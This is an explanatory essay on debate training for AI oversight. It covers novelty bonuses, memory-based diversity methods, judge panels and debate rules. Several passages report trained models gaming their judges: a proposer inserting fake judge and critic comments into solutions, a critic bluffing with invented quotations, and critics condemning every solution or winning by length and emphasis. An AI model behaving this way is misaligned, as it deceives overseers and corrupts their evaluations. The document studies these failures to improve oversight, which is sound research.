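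Suppose six of eight critiques complain of a missing step, one disputes the formula and one tests a small case. Each missing-step critique differs from two of the other seven, so its win rate of 0.60 is multiplied by 2/7, giving a reward of 0.17. The small-case test differs from all seven and keeps its full 0.60. Training lowers the probability of the common complaint, and the discount shrinks as the complaint becomes rarer. If all eight critiques make the same argument, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing, so DARLING cannot recover an argument that never appears in a sample.

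The researchers compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4o picks a model's answers over a baseline's, adjusting for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread of rewards | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely text | 45.6% | 3.53 |
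| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Quality × share of new four-word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING was the only training method here that produced more distinct answers than the original model. It also drops GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, and that change alone accounts for 3.9 of its 6.5-point lead in quality. The change helps variety too, since DARLING gave only 3.35 distinct answers with the division restored. Someone training a debate model with a noisy judge has good reason to try dropping the division first, because doing so doesn't require a classifier.

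On competition mathematics, DARLING raised the share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved in one attempt from 23.4 to 26.9 per cent, and the share solved within 128 attempts from 53.4 to 61.0 per cent. Rewarding new four-word sequences instead lowered the one-attempt share to 22.5 per cent. The model often earned that reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. A debater rewarded for unusual wording could do the same without making a new argument.

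### Three speeches and the weight on novelty

In DARLING's tests, adding a novelty bonus worked about as well as multiplying on most measures. But the two methods can rank individual speeches very differently, as an invented example shows. Novelty runs from 0 to 1, and in the last column it is rewarded only when a speech wins at least half its debates.

| Speech | Win rate | Novelty | Win rate + 0.3 × novelty | Win rate + novelty | Win rate × novelty | Win rate + novelty, above threshold |
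|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Novel and strong | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.45 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Novel and weak | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

At a weight of 0.3, the novel and strong speech ranks first and the weak one last, as a trainer would want. At a weight of 1, the weak speech overtakes the common one, and multiplying has the same effect. The order a trainer would want holds for any weight between about 0.07 and 0.62, but that range depends on these numbers and would shift as the debater changed.

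A threshold is more robust, because the weak speech then earns nothing for being new, however heavily novelty is weighted. The main difficulty is noise in the judge's votes. If the judge votes eight times and a speech needs at least four votes to pass, a speech with a true win rate of 0.20 still passes about 6 per cent of the time, and one with a true win rate of 0.65 fails about 11 per cent of the time.

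The threshold should also apply to an argument's win rate on the question being debated, not its average across all questions. A threshold on the average would exclude the small-case test described earlier, which lost most of its debates but usually won on the problems where it exposed the error. Any win-rate threshold can still exclude a sound argument if the judge fails to recognise it as sound.

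### Novelty against a memory of past outputs

Comparing speeches within one group cannot reveal that a model is returning to arguments from last week. Work on self-play between question-writers and solvers has met this problem. *R-Zero* (2025) starts both roles from one base model. The writer earns most when the solver's repeated answers split evenly, and in each batch it pays a penalty for questions worded like one another:

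reward = min(s, 1 − s) − λ · (size of the question's cluster / size of the batch)

Here s is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The clusters are based on BLEU, which measures how much the word sequences in different texts overlap.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that this penalty fell during training while real repetition rose. Variety within each batch hid repetition across rounds, because the writer could bring back questions that had earned high rewards earlier. New wording also hid repetition, as when a puzzle about chickens and rabbits became one about cars and wheels with the same method of solution. GPT-4o judged 71 per cent of R-Zero's new questions equivalent to earlier ones at first, and 84 per cent later.

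R-Diverse stores past questions and subtracts a second penalty for resembling them:

P = 0.5 · max(0, m₁ − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, m₂ − 0.25)

where m₁ is the similarity to the closest stored question and m₂ is the average similarity to all of them. To see past the wording, a coding model first turns each question into a short program that would solve it, and an encoder compares the programs. The solver also practises on some stored questions, so that it does not forget them. Repetition fell from 59 to 53 per cent over the run. Removing the memory penalty and replay together cost 3.0 points of average mathematics accuracy, and removing the comparison of programs cost 2.1.

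*OCNR*, also at ICML 2026, trains a "seen detector" on a buffer of problems that the solver has already practised on. The detector uses the solver's internal representations, and the method penalises the writer when the detector flags a new problem as familiar. The method can be added to existing self-play systems, and according to the abstract it lessens the decline over repeated rounds and consistently improves results.

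Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) later compared these methods with their own, R-Quest, in *Questioning the Questions*. The two papers report these averages over seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, using each method's best round out of at most five.

| Method | In *R-Diverse* | In *Questioning the Questions* |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| OCNR | not tested | 49.6 |
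| R-Diverse | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| R-Quest | not tested | 51.6 |

R-Diverse beat R-Zero by 3.5 points in its own paper and by 0.7 in the rerun. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each paper reports the highest score for its own method, and the base model's scores differ between papers. Comparing only best rounds also understates the benefit of these methods, which aim to prevent later decline. In *R-Diverse*, R-Zero's score had dropped to 42.9 by the fifth round, about where it started.

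R-Zero's questions were often invalid as well as repetitive. Li, Huang and colleagues checked them with a stronger model and found that the share of valid ones fell from 76.5 to 39.5 per cent over five rounds. When they repaired 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273, the trained solver's average score rose from 46.5 to 49.9. They also found that grouping questions by word overlap had split the most common type into 22 clusters, so each copy received only a small penalty.

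R-Quest therefore checks validity first and then treats novelty as pass or fail. A frozen base model compares each question with eight others from the batch, and a single match removes the reward for difficulty. If a share p of the batch is of the same type as a question, that question passes with a probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43 per cent when p is 10 per cent and 6 per cent when p is 30 per cent. After ten rounds, R-Quest was 5.8 points above the base model and R-Zero was 11.6 below it. In debate, a trainer could similarly reward novelty only after a separate check that the argument is sound.

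The novelty test carries over to debate less well, because a solver learns little from a repeated question, while the same objection can be right on many problems. A critic penalised for every past use of the missing-step complaint would eventually avoid it even where a step was missing. R-Quest's gate would also be harsh, since an argument with a 40 per cent share would pass less than 2 per cent of the time. A debate memory would work better if it compared speeches only with earlier ones on the same question and gradually dropped old entries.

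Rewarding difference only from a particular text that the model might copy looks safer. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a problem-writer for tasks that move the solver in a useful direction, as measured on reference problems. When the writer's prompt contained the problem behind the reference, the writer learned to copy that problem. Multiplying the reward by novelty relative to that problem suppressed the copying. The consultants that Arnesen and colleagues trained similarly tended to reuse quotations from their first speech in their second. A trainer could multiply the reward for the second speech by how much its evidence differs from that in the first.

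### Why a novelty bonus conflicts with the zero-sum reward

In a debate with an ordinary reward, the two sides' win rates w₁ and w₂ always add up to 1. If each side also earns λ times its novelty n, the total becomes

(w₁ + λn₁) + (w₂ + λn₂) = 1 + λ(n₁ + n₂)

Both debaters can now gain at the same time, for instance by making unusual but irrelevant points. Irving and colleagues chose a zero-sum reward partly to prevent such shared interests. The question-writers above did not have this conflict because their reward was not the solver's loss.

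A debater may also give up wins for the bonus. With the bonus weighted at 0.3, a speech with a novelty of 0.8 that wins half its debates scores 0.74. The common speech, which earns no bonus, wins 70 per cent of its debates and scores 0.70. The debater would therefore choose the novel speech even though it wins 20 percentage points less often.

The possible damage grows with the weight. Suppose both copies of a debater in a symmetric debate have reached an equilibrium s of the modified game. No other argument j can then earn more in total against s, so

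w(j, s) − 0.5 ≤ λ(n(s) − n(j)) ≤ λ

The left side, for the best j, is the exploitability of s. With a weight of 0.3, a debater could therefore lose 80 per cent of debates to a new opponent, while a weight of 0.02 limits that to 52 per cent. These are worst cases, but they matter for a safety case that relies on the debaters being close to an equilibrium of the original game.

Giving each side a bonus proportional to its novelty minus its opponent's, λ(n₁ − n₂), makes the reward zero-sum again and removes the shared interest. But a debater can still sacrifice wins for novelty. A threshold limits this by denying the bonus to speeches that usually lose. The limit is tighter if the bonus goes only to speeches that score within the judge's margin of error of the best in their group.

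The trainer might also fade the bonus out, for example by starting with λ = 0.3, reducing it steadily to zero over the first half of training, and using win rate alone for the rest. Training then stops rewarding the debater for variety at the expense of wins, and any new argument that beats the old favourites can remain. A new argument that is only as good as the old ones may disappear again, because without the bonus the feedback favours frequent arguments. Fading therefore works better for adding arguments that were missing from the samples than for keeping equally good arguments similarly frequent.

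The bonus can differ between the two roles. Rewarding a proposer for being different may steer it away from a correct but standard solution. For a critic, novelty is most useful when the solution is wrong and the usual objection has failed to expose the error. On training problems with known answers, the trainer could give the critic the bonus only when the solution is wrong, to avoid rewarding new attacks on correct solutions.

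## Changing the judge and the rules of the debate

A novelty bonus rewards a debater for using other arguments, but it doesn't change the judge's preferences or the rules. If an objection wins because the judge overrates it, or because the rules give the other side no chance to answer, it keeps that advantage and will probably dominate again once the bonus fades. Strategy prompts and opponent pools have the same limitation. Changing the judge or the rules can remove the advantage, but this does not always make the arguments more varied, because another argument may come to dominate instead.

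Suppose the trainer of the critic with four argument types switches to a judge that gives less credit for pointing out a missing step. That argument's win rate falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and the other win rates stay the same. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty then gives these shares.

| Argument type | Old judge, b = 0.05 | New judge, b = 0.05 | Old judge, b = 0.01 | New judge, b = 0.01 |
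|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step is missing | 63% | 19% | 80% | 0.02% |
| The formula does not apply | 17% | 38% | 0.4% | 2% |
| A term is unclear | 4% | 9% | 0.002% | 0.01% |
| The method fails on a small case | 16% | 34% | 20% | 98% |

At b = 0.05, the effective number of types rises from 2.8 to 3.6. At b = 0.01, it falls from 1.7 to 1.1, because no other type matches the small-case test any more. That critic may be better after the change, but its arguments are less varied. Win rate and accuracy would not show this loss of variety, so a trainer who changes the judge or the rules should count argument types again.

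### Training with a critic and a word limit

Kenton and colleagues ran the most thorough test of debate rules during training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen and could solve about 66 per cent of the problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it. Each debater reasoned in private before writing the text that the judge and the opponent saw.

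| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 0.726 |
| Judge, with a critic | 0.747 |
| Correct answers | 0.773 |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak accuracy at 99.9 per cent, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic and fell without one. A trainer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

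Without a critic, the proposer converged on adding fake comments from the judge or the critic to its solutions. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. In one printed example, nine letters arrive on a secretary's pile during the day, and the problem is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer answers 128 and adds remarks in which "Bob", the critic, can find no flaws, and the judge accepts the answer. The correct answer is 704, because the ninth letter may have been typed before lunch or may arrive after some of the others have been typed.

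Debate training stopped the proposer from impersonating anyone, though the proposer still took shortcuts. The critic pointed out missing steps but also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

The balance between the two sides depended on a word limit. Critics in the early runs won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, though the proposer's accuracy held steady. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless some rule restrains them.

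A word limit removes the reward for length, but it can also exclude good arguments that need space. Some refutations fit easily. In another printed debate, the proposer finds the minimum of an expression by using a value that no three positive numbers can produce, and the critic explains this in fewer than 100 words. A refutation that works through several cases might not fit, and the researchers regret that the limit stops a critic from explaining subtle errors. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. Comparing the argument types in those runs would show whether the shorter limits reduced their variety.

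The critic's instructions affected its behaviour much less than its reward did. One prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. The other told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and, if it found no error, to direct the judge to the part most worth checking. Agreeing with a correct solution earned the critic almost nothing, and under both prompts critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later.

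Both prompts also called for a single decisive error. This keeps critiques focused, but it means that a critic can try a rare objection only by giving up its usual one. A rule allowing two short objections of different types, which no published run has used, would let the critic include both. However, the verdict would not show which objection had worked, so the common one might get credit for the rare one's success.

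What we ask the judge to decide also affects which objections win. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to rule on the proposer's final answer, not its reasoning. A critic can expose a bad step without showing that the answer is wrong, so the judge may still have to solve the problem. If the judge instead ruled on whether the disputed step is correct, a precise objection would be easier to check. But a proposer could then lose with a correct answer, and this rule is also untested.

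### A weaker judge rewards bluffing

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid critiques were almost all about copying errors. The problems and the reward rule had not changed, so the weaker judge had led to this shift in the critic's arguments.

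The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable when the proposer could rebut the critique, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with no critic. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as in debates with the normal judge. Preliminary runs with the normal judge had shown no benefit from the extra turn, presumably because its verdicts were already reliable.

Letting the proposer rebut the critic made the verdicts more accurate but did not visibly widen the arguments. In one printed debate, the critic asks the judge to examine a derivative carefully without saying what is wrong with it. The proposer replies that the calculation is standard, and the judge sides with the proposer. Because the proposer can answer a bluff but not a real error, one would expect rebuttals to encourage better objections. But the critic kept bluffing in these runs, and the proposer's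 rebuttals filled up with capital letters and accusations.

A mechanical check might do more to stop critics from bluffing with invented quotations. The program that verifies quotations in debates about stories could also compare a critic's quotations with the proposer's solution, though the critic could still misread a genuine quotation.

Changing how the judge reads solutions did not help in the runs without a critic. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster. When the proposer had to write numbered steps of limited length, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. These results are a reason to test a new rule before relying on it, even if it seems sensible.

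### Testing rules by selection alone

Best-of-N sampling can test debate rules without training. Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions to each question from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, the judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The group calculated the average score each solution would get if the critic used the most damaging of m critiques, then selected the highest-scoring of n solutions. Raising n optimises the proposer and raising m optimises the critic, so the two effects can be measured separately.

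As described earlier, adding a critic reduced over-fitting to the judge, but selecting stronger critiques did not clearly help further. A rebuttal raised accuracy on programming questions and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, the researchers gave the proposer more room to think instead. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but not on proofs.

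The effect varied between questions. Choosing stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the stronger critiques were better at finding numerical counterexamples by testing small cases, as in the running example. In one question, the proposer guesses a formula for the expected number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point on a tree with N arms of length M. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. The calculation in a weak critique also gives 6, which happens to match the formula, and the judge gives the proposer a 59 per cent chance of being right. A stronger critique gets 4 and presents this as a counterexample, and the judge's estimate falls to zero.

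The true value is 5. From the centre, the walk takes one step to the end of an arm, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other end. Both the formula and the number that the judge accepted are wrong. The judge rewarded a small-case test without checking it, so a critic trained against this judge could learn to claim counterexamples to correct solutions too. Rewarding a rare type of argument is useful only if the judge can tell sound uses of it from unsound ones.

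A follow-up by one of the researchers suggests that extra critiques helped mainly through averaging. Scoring a solution against many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while favouring the most damaging ones added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. A trainer could therefore score each proposal against several critiques and average the scores, although this dilutes rare refutations. If seven critiques each leave the proposer with a score of 0.8 and the eighth reduces it to zero, the average is still 0.7.

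Optimising the critic brought no clear gain, but these results cannot show whether the critic would benefit from arguments it almost never makes. If an argument appears in one critique in a thousand, the 50 critiques of a solution have about a 5 per cent chance of including it. Selecting harder among those critiques cannot help when the argument is absent, whereas reinforcement learning could make it more common over many updates once it had appeared and won.

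Selection also misses habits that spread across questions. Kenton and colleagues found signs of such habits when they trained on only a fifth of their problems. Training with rewards for correct answers generalized to new problems much less well than before, while training with rewards from the judge suffered less. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. A low-effort argument that exploits those errors would spread easily.

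The two projects also had different results on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that a prompted critic was enough on most questions. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than no critic. Best-of-N may be too weak to reach the stage at which a proposer learns to beat a fixed critic. It is still useful for rejecting bad rules early, although a full set of 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique cost about $500 per question.

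### The same debates before people and models

Whether debate helps can depend on the judge, even when the debaters stay the same. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) generated 200 debates on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three turns each, of at most 100 words per turn. Judges picked the statement they thought was true before and after reading a debate.

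| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

All of these changes except Claude Sonnet 4's were statistically significant. People and models are hard to compare directly because the models probably knew many of the facts from training and so had less room to improve. The differences among the models are harder to explain this way, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at the same level and moved in opposite directions.

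The researchers also instructed the judge models to start from a false general belief about the topic. With these judges, debate raised the share of correct verdicts from 4 to 20 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and lowered it from 13 to 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Debate would therefore increase the reward for arguing for the truth when Gemini judged and reduce it when Claude did. The researchers did not train debaters on these rewards. They also did not sort speeches by type of argument, so the results do not show which arguments each judge favoured.

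AI judges are sometimes more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, 2025), AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.1 per cent for people and 69.8 per cent for AI judges without personas. A trainer therefore has to test the judge they plan to use on the kind of question it will judge.

Using human judges throughout training would be slow. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human decisions across all their experiments, roughly enough for one update in the mathematics runs that used 512 debates at a time. Human verdicts are more practical for checking or retraining an AI judge.

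### Panels and rotating judges

A panel of judges can weaken an error that only some of its members make. In the earlier example, a judge gave ten points too many to the objection that a formula does not apply, and at b = 0.01 that objection grew to about 99 per cent of the critic's speeches. If the reward is instead the average of five judges' scores and only one judge has the bias, the bonus shrinks to two points and the objection's share to about 3 per cent. The missing-step complaint then dominates again, with 78 per cent, and the small-case test has 19 per cent. If all five judges share the bias, the bonus stays at ten points.

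The way a panel combines its votes also affects how varied the arguments stay. If five judges vote independently, an argument that convinces each of them 60 per cent of the time wins a majority 68 per cent of the time, while one that convinces each of them 55 per cent of the time wins a majority 59 per cent of the time. Majority voting widens the gap from five points to nine, so training favours the stronger argument more sharply. Majority voting is useful for a final verdict, but averaging the votes preserves more variety during training.

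Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges on fixed debates, without training. When they combined human judgments by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 63 per cent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65 per cent. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did not improve significantly under either method, and seven copies did not do significantly better than three.

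Letting the judges discuss the debate had mixed effects. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of seven that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. Since models and personas varied together, either could have caused the gain.

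The natural choice for debate training would be a panel of different models that vote separately, so that they cannot copy one another's errors. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with mixed panels, and no published debate training run has used one. A panel of five also needs five times as many judge calls as a single judge, although each call may take little compute compared with generating the debate.

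Rotating judges takes less compute than having the full panel score every debate. If the trainer picks one of five judges at random for each debate, the expected reward is the same as the panel's average, but each score is noisier. Speeches that compete within a group should all go to the same judge. Otherwise, a speech may score well only because it drew a lenient judge. A debater might also learn a separate trick for each judge if the prompt names the judge or the judges ask questions, since either could reveal which judge is scoring.

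### Retraining the judge

Retraining the judge can correct an error that every available judge shares, if the trainer has reliable labels. In Anthropic's 2023 runs, retraining dealt with the stock opening the debater used when arguing for wrong answers.

Retraining the judge might also increase the reward for rare arguments. Suppose half the solutions are wrong. The critic says a step is missing in 80 per cent of wrong solutions and 60 per cent of right ones, and reports a small case where the solution fails in 10 per cent of wrong solutions and 1 per cent of right ones. If the critic says a step is missing, the chance that the solution is wrong is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57 per cent. If it reports a failed small case, the chance is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91 per cent. A judge that learns these frequencies will give the rare argument much more weight than the common one.

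The judge can learn this only if the rare argument appears in its training data. With these frequencies, 1,000 labelled debates would contain about 50 failed small cases in wrong solutions and five in right ones. An argument a hundred times rarer would probably not appear. The trainer could use strategy prompts to add examples for both right and wrong solutions, so that the judge learns to check the argument instead of relying on its form.

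The critic will adapt to the new judge, perhaps by claiming that small cases fail when they don't, so one round of retraining is unlikely to be enough. A judge that trains only on recent debates may also forget how to resist old tricks. Keeping some earlier debates in its training data would help prevent this, as a pool of old opponents does for debaters. Retraining the judge also makes training harder to interpret, because a debater's win rate may fall when the judge improves or when the debater gets worse. Scoring debates with a fixed outside judge can help distinguish the two.

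Retraining the judge on labelled questions makes sense when they are a small part of the whole and what the judge learns from them carries over to the rest. If the trainer knew the answers to all the questions, it could reward correct answers directly and do without debate. For questions without an answer key, people would have to supply the labels, and the judge would learn their mistakes too.

### Last words, penalties and a free choice of side

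Debate rules can easily create or remove the advantage of speaking last. In the mathematics runs where the critic condemned every solution, it could save its attack for the final turn. If both sides wrote their closing statements at the same time, neither could wait for the other to finish before attacking. A new accusation in a closing statement would still go unanswered, so the judge would also have to ignore any point first raised there.

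Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns throughout because earlier work had found that judges favoured the second speaker. They also showed each debate in both orders. No published run has tested whether simultaneous closings widen a trained critic's arguments. Making every turn simultaneous could narrow them, because a debater who can't see the opponent's latest speech has to write something that suits whatever the opponent might say. Making only the last turn simultaneous would avoid most of this risk.

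A penalty for spurious critiques would address the critic's incentive to attack everything. Suppose an attack wins 80 per cent of the votes against a wrong solution and 20 per cent against a right one, while conceding always earns the critic 5 per cent. Without a penalty, it should attack even when it is certain that the solution is right. If attacking a right solution costs 0.5, and the critic thinks the solution is right with probability q, an attack is worth

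0.8(1 − q) + (0.2 − 0.5)q = 0.8 − 1.1q

This is more than 0.05 only when q is below about 68 per cent. A critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones then has a reason to drop complaints that fit any solution and look for specific errors. But if 75 per cent of solutions are right and the critic can't tell which, it does best by always conceding. The penalty would then end the constant condemnation, but it would also eliminate any rare refutations.

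The penalty also needs known answers or an independent check, because a penalty decided by the same judge would repeat that judge's errors. Allowing draws is a milder way to let a critic avoid a false attack, but in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues it did no better than training without a critic.

Letting debaters choose their side might reduce their need for tricks to defend false answers. But both may choose the same side and have nothing to argue about, as happened in the mathematics runs when both copies submitted solutions. They would also get less practice at refuting false claims. One compromise is to let the proposer choose its answer and let the critic decide whether to attack or concede. The runs by Kenton and colleagues show that offering this choice in the prompt is not enough, because the critic stops conceding if only attacks earn reward.
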